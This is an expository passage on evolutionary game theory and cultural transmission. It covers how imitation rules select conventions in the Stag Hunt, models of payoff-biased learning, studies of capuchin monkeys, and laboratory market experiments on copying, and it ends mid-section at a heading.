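In the Stag Hunt, here with slightly different payoffs from before, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters, so a Stag hunter gets 4 if the other also hunts stag and 0 otherwise. A Hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts stag and 2 if both hunt hare. Everyone hunting stag is the efficient equilibrium, the convention that gives everyone the highest payoff. Everyone hunting hare is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which means Hare is the better choice when half the population follows each convention. In that case, Hare gets 2.5 on average and Stag gets 2.

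If a share x of the population hunts stag, Stag earns 4x and Hare earns 2 + x, which are equal at x = 2/3. Under the replicator equation, Stag takes over if its initial share is above two thirds, and Hare takes over if it is below. With occasional experimentation, though, a finite population eventually leaves either convention, so the two can be compared by how much time it spends in each. A convention is stochastically stable if the share of time spent there does not shrink to zero as experimentation becomes ever rarer. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced the idea in 1990.

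### Counting experiments

Suppose 100 people all play each other, and everyone then adopts the strategy with the higher average payoff. After that, each person switches at random with a small probability ε. If everyone hunts hare, 68 people must switch in the same round before Stag earns more and the population moves to it. If everyone hunts stag, 33 switches are enough to move the population to Hare. These probabilities are roughly proportional to ε⁶⁸ and ε³³. Making switches ten times rarer therefore makes leaving Hare 10³⁵ times rarer relative to leaving Stag, and the share of time the population spends at Stag goes to zero as ε approaches zero.

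*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) used this kind of reasoning to show that the population ends up at the risk-dominant convention. The result is much the same whether people work out a best reply or copy the strategy that earns more on average, since with two strategies in use both rules favor the same one. Pairwise proportional imitation also leads to Hare if people compare average payoffs, because nobody copies the strategy that earns less, so only experiments can carry the population over the tipping point.

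### Two experimenters who meet

In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching*, Robson and Vega-Redondo (1996) reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, people meet in random pairs and respond to the average payoff each strategy actually earned in those meetings.

The population again starts with 100 Hare hunters. If two of them try Stag in the same round, they meet each other with probability 1/99. They then earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2, and the whole population copies them. If ε is one in a thousand, this happens about once in 20,000 rounds. Luck helps the population much less in leaving Stag. Even if everyone who tries Hare meets a Stag hunter and earns 3, the average Stag hunter earns at least as much unless more than a fifth of the population has switched. Stag is therefore stochastically stable, because leaving it takes at least 21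 experiments, compared with two for leaving Hare.

The argument holds only if the population is large enough. In a group of four, one Hare hunter earns 3 while the three Stag hunters average 8/3, so a single experiment ends the efficient convention. In *Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching of Players*, Miękisz shows that such reversals can occur in populations of any size, given suitable payoffs. For example, if hunting hare beside a Stag hunter paid 3.9 instead of 3, Hare would be stochastically stable in groups of up to 40.

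This result also depends on people seeing how each strategy did across the whole population. Suppose instead that they revise one at a time and compare their latest payoff with that of one other person, as in Schlag's model. A lone Stag hunter always gets 0, so nobody copies them, and leaving Hare still takes two experiments. But a lone Hare hunter gets 3, while the Stag hunter matched with them gets 0. If that Stag hunter compares payoffs with the Hare hunter, they may switch, and the same can happen again until nobody hunts stag. Leaving Stag therefore takes only one experiment, so copying from single encounters leads to Hare when experiments are rare enough. Robson and Vega-Redondo's population avoids this because a Stag hunter who gets 0 can see that other Stag hunters are doing well.

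### How many meetings, and how many people

If people meet many partners before they revise, two experimenters are unlikely to spend most of their meetings with each other, and each strategy's average payoff comes close to its expected value. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009), in *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, use this to explain the conflict between the two results. When the number of meetings is fixed, however large, the lucky draw has some positive probability, and it becomes the main way out of Hare once experiments are rare enough. If the experimentation rate is fixed instead, the lucky draw becomes negligible once there are enough meetings, and the count of experiments by Mailath and colleagues applies.

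The effect is already large in a population of twelve, if everyone adopts the strategy with the higher realised average and then experiments with the probability shown:

| Meetings per round | Experimentation rate | Share of time at Stag | Average wait to leave Hare, in rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 80% | 1,700 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 1.9 million |
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 85% | 1.8 trillion |

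With ten meetings, two Stag hunters come out ahead only if they meet each other at least six times, which has a probability of about 1 in 12,000. When people experiment once in 100 decisions, it is far more common for three or four people to try Hare at once and end the efficient convention. When they experiment once in 100,000 decisions, even three simultaneous experiments are less likely than two Stag hunters getting lucky.

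Ellison and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears for a class of imitation rules that respond smoothly to payoffs. Under these rules, people sometimes copy a strategy that is doing slightly worse, so a single experimenter has some chance of winning over the population even without a lucky meeting. Added randomness in who meets whom changes the odds only a little, and the result is the same whether one first lets the number of meetings grow or first lets experiments become rare.

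A large population has much the same effect as many meetings, because individual luck averages out across people. Miękisz proves that if people revise one at a time and the experimentation rate is fixed at a low level, a large enough population spends nearly all its time with most people hunting hare. When two Stag hunters meet, only one other person can respond before everyone meets new partners, and the two probably won't meet Stag hunters again in the next round. If everyone revises at once, a single lucky round moves the whole population, so Stag, the efficient convention, can persist in large populations too.

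### A criterion for copying one person at a time

For a wide class of copying rules, an integral determines which convention is favoured. Fudenberg and Imhof study rules under which at most one person switches at a time and people copy only strategies already in use. While two strategies are present, a switch in either direction is possible, but a switch to the better one is more likely.

Let up(x) be the probability that the next change adds a user of A when a share x of the population uses it, and down(x) the probability that it removes one. In the calculation of fixation probabilities for the Fermi rule, each extra user of A added down/up times as much to A's chances as the previous one. The first of these increments is the chance that a lone A user takes over. The last is the chance that a lone B user takes over a population of A users. Dividing the first by the last therefore gives the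 product of up/down over every possible mix. If experiments with A and B are equally common and very rare, this product is also the ratio of time spent at the two conventions. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and in a large population of N people

ln(time at A / time at B) ≈ N ∫₀¹ ln[up(x)/down(x)] dx

The population spends almost all its time at A if the integral is positive, and at B if it is negative.

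Under the Fermi rule, up/down is exp(βG), where G is A's payoff advantage. The integral is therefore β times the average of G over all values of x. In a two-person game, that average equals A's advantage when half the population uses each strategy, so the Fermi rule leads to the risk-dominant convention at every positive β. In the Stag Hunt, G is 3x − 2, which averages −0.5. With 100 people and β = 0.1, the population spends less than 1 per cent of its time at Stag.

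The Moran process, in which people pick whom to copy in proportion to fitness, can reject a convention that is both efficient and risk-dominant. Suppose A earns 5 against A and 0.1 against B, while B always earns 2.2. A pays more when everyone uses it, and it also earns more in an evenly split population, 2.55 against 2.2. At full selection strength, fitness equals payoff and up/down is the ratio of the two payoffs. The comparison is then between

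∫₀¹ ln(0.1 + 4.9x) dx ≈ 0.69 and ln 2.2 ≈ 0.79

so the integral is about −0.10 and B prevails. In a population of 100, B is the convention more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A's users earn only 1/22 of what B's users earn when A is very rare, and about 2.3 times as much when A is nearly universal. Because the process depends on ratios, the first disadvantage outweighs the second. At selection strengths below about 0.56, everyone's baseline fitness softens these ratios enough for A to prevail.

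Two rules that both give the replicator equation can lead to opposite conventions. Sandholm compares two such rules in a game where the safe strategy always pays 2 and the efficient one pays 1 + 2x, where x is its share of the population. Each strategy therefore earns more at half of the possible starting points. Under the first rule, people copy someone with probability proportional to that person's payoff. Under the second, they copy out of dissatisfaction, with probability proportional to 4 minus their own payoff. The integral for the efficient strategy is about −0.045 under the first rule, which favours the safe convention, and +0.045 under the second, which favours the efficient one. With 200 people, the odds are thousands to one in each case.

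The mean dynamic depends on the difference between the two switching probabilities, but the share of time the population spends at each convention in the long run depends on their ratio. When nearly everyone follows the efficient convention, its users earn 3 and the others earn 2. If people copy out of dissatisfaction, one person then leaves the convention for every two who switch back. If they copy success, two leave for every three who switch back. When nearly everyone follows the other convention, the two ratios swap, so copying success protects that convention better. However, copying out of dissatisfaction does not always favor the efficient convention. In the Stag Hunt, the same rule gives an integral of exactly zero. If people are dissatisfied with probability proportional to 5 minus their payoff, the integral is −0.10, and Hare prevails.

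In the Hawk-Dove game, the order of limits stopped mattering once there were committed users, who let the population leave a convention without waiting for an experiment. In a coordination game, the order doesn't matter even without them, because the same integral determines the outcome either way. Adding one committed user of each strategy therefore makes the process start sooner but doesn't make the efficient convention more likely to win.

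### Neighbours and groups

Copying can favour the efficient convention more strongly when people play with a few neighbours but can see how others further away are doing. The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Simon Weidenholzer have studied this case. A circle of Stag hunters and Hare hunters shows how it can work.

Each person plays with the neighbour on either side, adds up the two payoffs and copies the highest earner they can see. Suppose three people in a row hunt stag while everyone else hunts hare. The middle stag hunter earns 8 and the two at the ends earn 4 each. The hare hunters next to the group earn 5, and the other hare hunters earn 4.

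If people see only their immediate neighbours, nothing changes. The Hare hunter at the border keeps hunting hare because the Stag hunter next to them earns only 4, and the Stag hunter at the border keeps hunting stag because the middle Stag hunter earns 8. But if people can see two places in each direction, the Hare hunter at the border also sees the 8 and switches. The group of Stag hunters then grows by one person at each end each round. In a circle of 99 people, they take over in 48 rounds.

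The border Hare hunter has copied a strategy that doesn't yet succeed in their position. Their payoff first falls from 5 to 4, and rises to 8 only a round later, when the next neighbour has also switched. Someone choosing a best reply to their current neighbours would have kept hunting hare, and the efficient convention would not have spread.

Hare hunters cannot return in the same way. As long as three Stag hunters in a row remain anywhere on the circle, the middle one earns 8 and the group expands again. At least a third of the population must experiment at once to remove every such group, whereas three neighbouring experimenters are enough to move the population from Hare to Stag, whatever the size of the circle.

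People can also choose whom to play with. In *Decentralization and the Coordination Problem*, Oechssler (1994) divides the population into groups and lets people move between them. From a general distribution of starting points, learning then almost always leads to the efficient equilibrium. Suppose there are 50 groups of ten and everyone starts with Stag or Hare at random. A group needs eight Stag hunters for Stag to earn more. Only about 5 per cent of groups start with that many, but there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one does. One such group can be enough to spread Stag through the population if people can see that its members are doing better and are free to join it. A single mixed population of 500 would almost certainly start below the tipping point.

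### Cooperation in repeated games

Fudenberg and Imhof apply their criterion to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which can become a kind of Stag Hunt. People choose among four strategies. The first always cooperates and the second always defects. The third, tit-for-tat, cooperates at first and then does whatever the other player did last. The fourth, win-stay, lose-shift, also starts by cooperating, then cooperates after mutual cooperation or mutual defection and defects after any other result.

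With the first section's payoffs and ten rounds per game, two tit-for-tat players average 3 per round and two defectors average 1. When a defector meets a tit-for-tat player, the defector averages 1.4 and the tit-for-tat player 0.9. Tit-for-tat does better than defection once about 6 per cent of the population uses it. It is efficient and risk-dominant against defection, so the Fermi rule would favour it if these were the only strategies.

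Unconditional cooperation changes this. It earns as much as tit-for-tat when no defectors are present, so a single unconditional cooperator can take over by chance, with probability 1/N. Defectors can then exploit everyone and soon take over. To restore cooperation, tit-for-tat must spread from a single user past the 6 per cent threshold, with selection working against it until it gets there. In a large population, this is much less likely than the drift to unconditional cooperation. Fudenberg and Imhof prove that if experiments become rare first and the population then grows, defection prevails for any finite number of rounds.

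At intermediate population sizes, the outcome can be the reverse. If there are only the first three strategies and people use the Fermi rule with β = 1 to compare average payoffs per round, the fixation formula implies that tit-for-tat prevails about 80 per cent of the time with 100 people, a little under half the time with 1,000, and less than 1 per cent of the time with 3,000. Longer games lower the threshold, to about half a per cent with 100 rounds, so cooperation can survive in larger populations.

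Fudenberg and Imhof show that when all four strategies are available, a population that is neither too small nor too large mostly cooperates if the games are long enough. If two rounds of mutual cooperation give a higher payoff than exploiting someone once and then defecting together, the population plays tit-for-tat about two thirds of the time and win-stay, lose-shift about one third. From either strategy, it can drift to the other or to unconditional cooperation. After a drift to unconditional cooperation, defectors take over, and tit-for-tat then replaces them. Tit-for-tat is more common because a population that leaves win-stay, lose-shift reaches tit-for-tat by either route, whereas one that leaves tit-for-tat can return to it without passing through win-stay, lose-shift.

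### Waiting for the long run

Stochastic stability describes where a population spends its time over an unlimited period, but a convention may last longer than anyone could observe. Suppose 100 people hunt stag and use the Fermi rule with β = 1, and each experiments in one decision out of a thousand. Hare is stochastically stable, but the fixation formula implies that it would take nearly a billion rounds on average to take over. With 1,000 people, it would take about 10⁷³ rounds. In practice, a population that starts with Stag will keep it, as the replicator equation predicts.

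This objection is weaker where a small group can start the change. Robson and Vega-Redondo stress that convergence in their model is relatively fast, and their two experimenters need to meet only once. On the circle with wider observation, a larger population shortens the wait, because there are more places where three neighbours might experiment together. If people experiment once in every thousand decisions, the first trio to do so appears after about ten million rounds among 99 people, but after about 100,000 rounds among 10,000. Stag then needs about 5,000 more rounds to spread around the larger circle.

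## Is payoff-biased cultural transmission the same process?

Anthropologists and biologists reached similar equations by studying how skills, beliefs and customs pass from person to person. In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson adapted the mathematics of population genetics to this question. They tracked cultural variants, alternative ways of doing something that people learn from each other, much as geneticists track versions of a gene.

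If learners copy people at random, a variant's expected share doesn't change. Boyd and Richerson called transmission biased when learners favour some variants, or some people, over others. Payoff-biased transmission is a tendency to learn from people who are doing well.

### Choosing whom to learn from

A child or a newcomer may have no payoff of their own to compare with anyone else's. Suppose such learners pick one person from the whole population, giving a person with payoff F a weight of 1 + sF, where s is the strength of the bias. If a share p of the population uses variant A, A's share after everyone has learned is

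p′ = p(1 + sF_A)/(1 + sF̄)

where F̄ is the average payoff. Subtracting p gives the change:

Δp = s p(F_A − F̄)/(1 + sF̄)

The denominator makes this the same kind of equation as the Moran process. When the bias is weak enough that sF̄ is far below 1, the denominator is close to 1 and the equation is approximately the replicator equation with its rate multiplied by s. In the example where a fifth of people use A and get 0.8 while the rest get 0.5, A gains 0.0045 in a round at s = 0.1, close to the 0.0048 that the weak-bias formula gives. At s = 10, A gains 0.073, but the formula overestimates the gain as 0.48.

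Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, show that the replicator dynamics can describe payoff-biased transmission even when beliefs vary continuously. Most share-cropping contracts in Illinois, for example, give the landowner either half the crop or two thirds, though any fraction is possible. If learners shift what they observe towards one of two such standards, and this pull is much stronger than the bias towards copying successful people, the population soon behaves as if there were only two variants. The bias towards successful people then determines which variant takes over.

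### Adding conformity

Under conformist transmission, learners adopt the majority's variant with a probability higher than its share of the population. If each learner looks at three random people and does what most of them do, a variant's share will rise from 80 per cent to about 90 per cent in the next round, whatever its payoff.

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, combine the two biases in one equation. If G is A's payoff minus B's, divided by the largest gap possible, and c is the weight on conformity, then

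Δp = p(1 − p)[(1 − c)G + c(2p − 1)]

When the conformity strength c is zero, this model is the discrete-time replicator equation, even if the payoff bias is strong. The conformity term is negative whenever less than half the population uses A. This term resembles the popularity weight in Ellison and Fudenberg's model of technology choice.

If A's payoff is always 0.3 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, A spreads from any starting share as long as c is below 0.3/1.3, or about 0.23. At c = 0.4, it spreads only if more than 27.5 per cent of people already use it. In the example it starts at 20 per cent, so it dies out and everyone ends up with the worse variant.

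Henrich and Boyd use this to explain why people punish those who don't contribute to a common project, although punishing lowers their own payoff. When nearly everyone contributes, punishers have only mistakes to punish, so they earn just slightly less than people who never punish. A little conformity can outweigh that difference. If each punishment takes a quarter as much from the punisher as from the person punished, and people fail to contribute by mistake 4 per cent of the time, Henrich and Boyd's formula requires a weight on conformity of only about 1 per cent. Without punishment, contributors always lose the full amount they contribute, and sustaining contributions would require a weight on conformity of more than half.

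A better variant can also get past such a threshold when people sometimes copy members of other groups. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson take an imitation model that yields the replicator equation and extend it to a population divided into groups. The Cultural Evolution Society's *Unit 5*, a teaching text, simulates a similar case with the Fermi rule and no conformity. Within a group, the better norm spreads only if a third of the members already follow it. It starts at 60 per cent in one group and 10 per cent in the other. When 1 per cent of observations cross between the groups, the second group keeps the worse norm. At 2 per cent, fluctuations grow until the better norm takes over there too.

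### Prestige, uncertainty and dissatisfaction

Learners often can't see payoffs, so they use other cues. Under prestige bias, they copy people whom others respect or pay attention to, whether or not the behaviour they copy helped earn that respect. Rachel Kendal's review chapter *Social Learning Strategies* gives the example of Fijian villagers who trust a successful yam grower's advice on medicinal plants because it is hard to tell who is good with medicines.

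Copying when uncertain is a rule about when to learn from others. Sticklebacks, for instance, rely more on other fish to find food when their own information is out of date. By itself, the rule doesn't favour any variant, since it affects only how many individuals revise at a time.

### Rogers's argument

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, showed that learning from others need not make a species more successful, though people commonly assume it must. He used an imaginary animal called the snerdwump. Some snerdwumps work out which behaviour suits the current environment, which lowers their fitness. Others avoid this loss by copying a random member of the previous generation. In each generation the environment is disturbed with probability u, after which old information is no better than a guess.

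Let q be the share of copiers. A copier's behaviour goes back to an individual learner τ generations ago with probability q^(τ−1)(1 − q), and no disturbance has occurred since then with probability (1 − u)^τ. If the right behaviour is worth 1 more than guessing, adding up over all τ gives copiers an expected gain of

(1 − q)(1 − u)/(1 − q(1 − u))

Suppose u is 0.1 and learning individually lowers the payoff by 0.5, so that individual learners always end up with 0.5. A rare copier gets 0.9, because nearly everyone they might copy has recent information. Copiers therefore leave more offspring and become more common, but their information gets older as they spread. At 89 per cent copiers, both types get 0.5 and the shares stop changing, so the average payoff is the same as it would be if nobody copied.

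Rogers points out that this conclusion holds even if people prefer to copy some people over others, as long as copying does worse than individual learning when everyone copies. Payoff bias alone is therefore not enough to change it.

One reply is that people copy selectively. *The evolution of social learning rules* (Kendal, Giraldeau and Laland, 2009) describes earlier work on "critical social learners", who copy first and learn for themselves only if the result is unsatisfactory. In the example, if everyone does this and can recognise a bad result without losing any payoff, copying gives the right behaviour 95 per cent of the time, because half of all disturbances leave the old behaviour suitable. Only one person in twenty then has to learn individually and loses the 0.5, so the average gain is 0.975.

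Another reply is that people improve what they copy, so later learners start from a better position than they could have reached alone. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* documents this outside the laboratory. Half of all entries were more than 90 per cent similar to the current leader, and fewer than 4 per cent consisted mostly of new code. Entrants could see every score, which made it far easier to copy the best entry than it is to copy the most successful people in most of life.

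Improvements can also come from outside the human population. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026), 1,155 people solved puzzles in which early losses led to much larger gains later. People tend to avoid such losses and seldom find the best strategy, but once machines had discovered it, people could learn it and pass it on.

A group of copiers may also gain at others' expense. Jost and Li (2013), in *Group level effects of social versus individual learning*, simulated buyers and sellers bargaining over a price between 0 and 50. When some sellers copied their best-paid neighbour and all the buyers learned individually, the price settled at 27 instead of 25. Copying the best-paid neighbour also did best in a contest among ten copying rules. But a higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers, so the sellers' gain doesn't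 answer Rogers's point about average success.

### Which learning rules evolve

Kendal and colleagues let genes for several copying rules compete with individual learning. Their payoff-biased learners copy a useful behaviour with probability equal to its benefit b, measured from 0 to 1. Learners who fail to copy it go without it, whereas unsuccessful copiers in Schlag's model keep their old action.

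Because of this difference, payoff-biased learners can sometimes invade a population of individual learners when the benefit b is small or large, but not when it is medium-sized. If the environment changes for a tenth of the population each generation, they can invade only if they save more than b(1 − 0.9b) in learning costs. A saving of 0.2 is enough when b is 0.25 or 0.9, but not when it is 0.5. Learners lose little by missing a small benefit, and most of them pick up a large one. They miss the medium-sized benefit more than half the time, and it is large enough for that loss to matter.

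Conformists can replace individual learners if the environment changes slowly. Suppose a useful behaviour stops working for 5 per cent of learners in each generation. Random copiers would gradually lose it. If conformists follow the majority of three people, the gain from conformity balances the loss when 94 per cent have a behaviour that works. In one of the paper's examples, the population's average fitness is then 1.18, compared with 1.15 for individual learners. This is a third reply to Rogers, but it is fragile, because conformists lose the useful behaviour if its share falls below 56 per cent.

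Kendal and colleagues predict that where copiers and individual learners coexist, the winning rule will be the one that can persist with the fewest individual learners. This rule needs less new information than its competitors, so it replaces them without raising average fitness, and the useful behaviour becomes rarer as a result.

These models treat each rule as inherited. In *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025) propose that people instead use experience to learn whose behaviour is worth copying. In one of their six experiments, 244 people chose repeatedly between two options while seeing what each had paid others. The option that paid others more was better for half of the participants and worse for the rest. Everyone then faced two new options. The fitted model implies that about 97 per cent of the first group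 chose the option that paid others more, compared with 34 per cent of the second.

This would make s in the equation above depend on people's experience, and the less successful variant would spread when s was negative. In a model from *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* (2026), learners' capacity to represent information also shifts the balance between copying at random, following the majority and copying the fittest.

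### The social learning tournament

In *Why Copy Others?*, Rendell and colleagues (2010) invited anyone to submit a learning strategy to a computer tournament, and received 104. In each round, a simulated agent could try a new behaviour, observe what another agent was doing, or use a behaviour it already knew to earn a payoff. Payoffs changed over time, and agents that earned more left more offspring with the same strategy. A strategy's score was its average share of the population over the last 2,500 rounds.

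The winning strategy, discountmachine, relied almost entirely on copying, although most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would win. It gave older information less weight. Copying did well even when it took no less effort than trying something new.

The reason was that agents usually used the best behaviour they knew, so anyone watching them mostly saw good behaviours. Suppose payoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each agent has tried three behaviours. A new behaviour chosen at random has an average payoff of 0.5, but the best of three has an average payoff of 0.75. A copier who watches a random agent therefore benefits from that agent's earlier comparisons without comparing any payoffs.

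### Monkeys opening fruit

Evidence from wild animals is harder to interpret, because researchers must separate payoff bias from other reasons for copying. In *Pay-off-biased social learning underlies the diffusion of novel extractive foraging traditions*, Barrett, McElreath and Perry (2017) gave panamá fruits to 25 wild capuchin monkeys in Costa Rica. The fruit has a hard husk and stinging hairs, and it is rare in the group's territory. But several adults had come from groups that ate it regularly, and they used different techniques.

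Over 75 days, observers recorded how the monkeys handled 1,441 fruits, how long each took to open and who was watching. Prising the seam apart with the canine teeth opened 89 per cent of fruits, in about 70 seconds on average. Chewing a hole opened 66 per cent and took about 330 seconds. No one in the group used the canine technique until an immigrant male introduced it. It then became the most common technique.

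Barrett and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each monkey's choice depended on its own past results and on what it had recently seen others do. Social information carried about 14 per cent of the weight on average, and more among young monkeys. Monkeys were more likely to copy techniques that opened fruit quickly, but the strength of this effect is quite uncertain (estimate 1.02, standard deviation 0.84).

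The monkeys showed no sign of conformity. If two techniques worked equally well and a monkey saw one of them a fifth of the time and the other the rest of the time, the average estimate implies that the rarer one would have 37 per cent of the influence. This would help a new technique to spread but also keep it from taking over completely. Young monkeys' mouths were also probably too small for the canine technique, so the most successful behaviour was not the best for everyone.

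By contrast, Dindo, Whiten and de Waal (2009), in *In-Group Conformity Sustains Different Foraging Traditions in Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, reported conformity in captive capuchins. They trained the leader of one group to open a feeding device by sliding and the leader of another to open it by lifting, and each group largely adopted its leader's method. But Barrett and colleagues point out that experiments with equally rewarding options can't reveal payoff bias. Canteloup, Cera and colleagues (2021), in *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning*, found evidence that wild vervet monkeys favour both successful techniques and high-ranking individuals.

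Rachel Kendal reviewed studies including Vale, Flynn and colleagues (2017), *Testing differential use of payoff-biased social learning strategies in children and chimpanzees*. She concludes that young children sometimes compare others' payoffs with their own, whereas chimpanzees appear to copy when their own payoff is poor. Copying when one's own payoff is poor is the dissatisfied copying that Gale and colleagues model, and we can't tell it apart from payoff comparison by looking only at how a behaviour spreads.

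Adoption curves have the same problem. Henrich (2001), in *Cultural transmission and the diffusion of innovations*, found that biased transmission always produces the S-shaped curves typical of new technologies, and that individual learning alone never does. This supports biased copying in general but doesn't distinguish payoff bias from other biases.

### Where the analogy breaks

The replicator equation assumes that a copier ends up with exactly the strategy they saw. Skills rarely pass on so accurately. In the 2002 paper, Henrich and Boyd model learners who all try to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, but a few surpass their model by luck. If α is the typical shortfall and β the spread of results, average skill changes in each round by

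−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of learners. With a shortfall of five times the spread, skill improves only if there are more than about 83 learners. In a smaller population it declines, even though everyone copies the best person available. Copying here constantly creates new variants, which the replicator equation cannot do, and population size affects the average direction of change as well as the size of chance fluctuations.

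Many people also learn from parents and elders without comparing payoffs. If a fraction v of learners copy a parent, and users of both variants have equally many children, payoff bias acts only on the remaining 1 − v, so change happens at 1 − v times the speed. Rachel Kendal reports that children copy adults over children their own age, even when the other child claims to know more about the task. With this preference, many learners may watch the same few people, which breaks the symmetric sampling that makes proportional imitation an improving rule. If those few people learned their methods long ago, children may pick up outdated behaviour.

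Success is also hard to attribute to a single trait. Suppose half the farmers in a village use a good yam-growing method and get a payoff of 0.8, while the rest get 0.5. A herbal remedy has no effect on payoffs, but 60 per cent of the good growers happen to use it, compared with 30 per cent of the others. Users of the remedy therefore earn 0.70 on average and non-users 0.61. If farmers copy in proportion to the payoff gap, and copy everything the other person does, the remedy's share rises from 45 to about 47 per cent in one round. It reaches 60 per cent once everyone uses the good growing method. If farmers copied only the growing method, the remedy would stay at 45 per cent.

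## Do people in experiments copy those who earn more?

In a laboratory, researchers control what people see of each other's choices and earnings, and record every decision. This gives better evidence than adoption curves, which look much the same under several kinds of copying. But a single decision often fits several rules.

### One choice, several explanations

In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010) had students play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of four neighbours. Two cooperators got 30 cents each, and two defectors got 10 cents each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got 40 cents and the cooperator got nothing. Each round, players chose one action for all four games, then saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

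Suppose a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours gets 60 cents, sees a defector get €1, and defects in the next round. This could be copying. It could also be a best reply, because defecting pays 40 cents more whatever the neighbours do. It could be a form of reinforcement, in which people repeat what has paid them well and drop what has not: the player may have disliked getting 60 cents and tried the only other action. Or the player may have switched for no reason connected with payoffs. A defector who keeps defecting is just as hard to classify.

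A good design rules out some of these explanations. People who don't know how payoffs arise can't calculate a best reply. If two groups get the same information about their own results but different information about other people's, reinforcement alone can't explain a difference in their behaviour. And if all of a person's neighbours made the same choice as that person, a switch to another choice can't be imitation of them.

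### Markets in which firms see each other's profits

Economists have often tested copying in markets where firms choose how much to produce, because copying the most profitable rival leads firms to the competitive output, which is higher than the Nash output they reach by playing best replies.

In an early experiment, four firms competed in each market for 40 periods. Total output would be 79 at the Nash equilibrium and 99 at the competitive outcome. In one version, players knew demand and costs and saw their rivals' total output. In another, they also saw each rival's output and profit. Over the last 35 periods, total output averaged 84 without the extra information and 91 with it. Players can calculate a best reply without that information, so best replies can't explain the difference. Copying can, but so can a wish to beat the others, since a firm can earn more than its rivals by producing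 more than they do.

Offerman, Potters and Sonnemans (2002), in *Imitation and Belief Learning in an Oligopoly Experiment*, added a third rule in markets with three firms. Firms might follow the rival whose output would be best for all of them if everyone adopted it. This leads to collusion, with low output and high joint profits. They ran three versions of the market, each with information meant to favour one of the rules, and the outcomes largely matched what the rules predicted. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth say several experiments confirm that copying the most successful competitor makes markets very competitive.

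### Watching rivals or watching peers

In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005) tested whether people's choices depend on whom they can observe. In each of 60 rounds, three players each chose one of five outputs, from 20 to 40 units. The price was 120 minus total output, and production cost nothing. The 162 players did not know the price rule or the production cost. They knew only that their payoff depended on the three choices in the same way in every round. The computer formed new groups each round within populations of nine, but every player kept the same position (X, Y or Z).

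After each round, some players saw the choices and profits of the two rivals they had just faced. Others saw those of the two players who held the same position in other groups, which is closer to Schlag's model. The rest saw both.

As in the earlier market example, a player who cuts output below the competitive level earns more than peers in other groups but less than rivals in the same group. Therefore, only the peers would copy the cut.

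Apesteguia and his co-authors prove that the long-run prediction is the same for a wide class of rules, whether people always copy the best result or do so only with some probability. It depends more on whom they see. They also simulated players who copied the best result four times in five and otherwise chose at random. The table compares average profits over the last 30 rounds:

| Whom players saw | Long-run prediction | Simulated profit | Observed profit |
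|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals in their own group | Competitive output, profit 0 | 205 | 605 |
| Both | In between | 591 | 691 |
| Peers in other groups | Nash equilibrium, profit 900 | 855 | 805 |

Profits were similar in the first round, and the later differences are statistically significant. Reinforcement alone would not produce these differences, but the effect is much smaller than in the simulations. The last row is weak evidence by itself, because players who chose among the five outputs at random would also average 855 points. The low profits of players who watched their rivals are harder to explain without copying, or at least a wish to get ahead.

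The individual decisions also point to copying. Players either chose the most profitable action in view or kept their own in 58 per cent of decisions, compared with the 35 per cent expected if they had chosen at random, with each action as common as in the experiment. Keeping one's own action is weak evidence of copying, but players also moved to an action that had done worse in only 8 per cent of decisions, compared with 16 per cent under random choice. About a tenth of the players made choices consistent with "imitate the best" in more than 80 per cent of their decisions.

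Players also experimented a great deal. In 42 per cent of decisions, those who saw only peers chose an action that nobody in view had just used. The figure was 33 per cent for those who saw only rivals and 27 per cent for those who saw both, and so had more actions in view.

The size of the payoff gap mattered, as it does under proportional imitation. When the gap between the best profit a player saw and the player's own grew by 100 points, the chance of changing action rose by about 5 percentage points among players who saw rivals and by 1 percentage point among those who saw peers. Among players who did change, the same increase raised the chance of choosing the best action by 5.5 and 2.5 percentage points, respectively. Apesteguia and colleagues fitted straight lines to these decisions, so we can't tell from their estimates whether the response is linear, the property that Schlag's theorem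 requires.

Under pure proportional imitation, only the profit gap should matter. But for a given gap, players were less likely to change actions when their own profit was higher. Once they decided to change, their own profit had little separate effect on whether they chose the best action. Players may therefore decide whether to change partly out of dissatisfaction, and decide which action to switch to by comparing profits.

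Apesteguia and colleagues also checked whether reinforcement could explain the result. Players were less likely to give up an action that had brought them a large share of their past earnings, but other people's profits still had an effect when the analysis allowed for this. Including reinforcement in the analysis roughly doubled the variation explained among players who saw only rivals or only peers. In another market experiment, players' own past results influenced them at least as strongly as imitation did.

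In a questionnaire, 10 of the 54 players who had seen only rivals described copying the top earner in their group, and 9 said they had chosen at random. Of the 54 who had seen only peers, 6 described copying them and 17 said they had chosen at random. Apesteguia and colleagues had expected people to find peers more useful to copy than rivals, who might face different payoffs. They suggest that people find copying especially attractive when they are competing with those they observe.

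Some market experiments find little copying. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) tested whether players in a similar market imitated successful firms and found them "rather reluctant to imitate".

### The Prisoner's Dilemma on a grid

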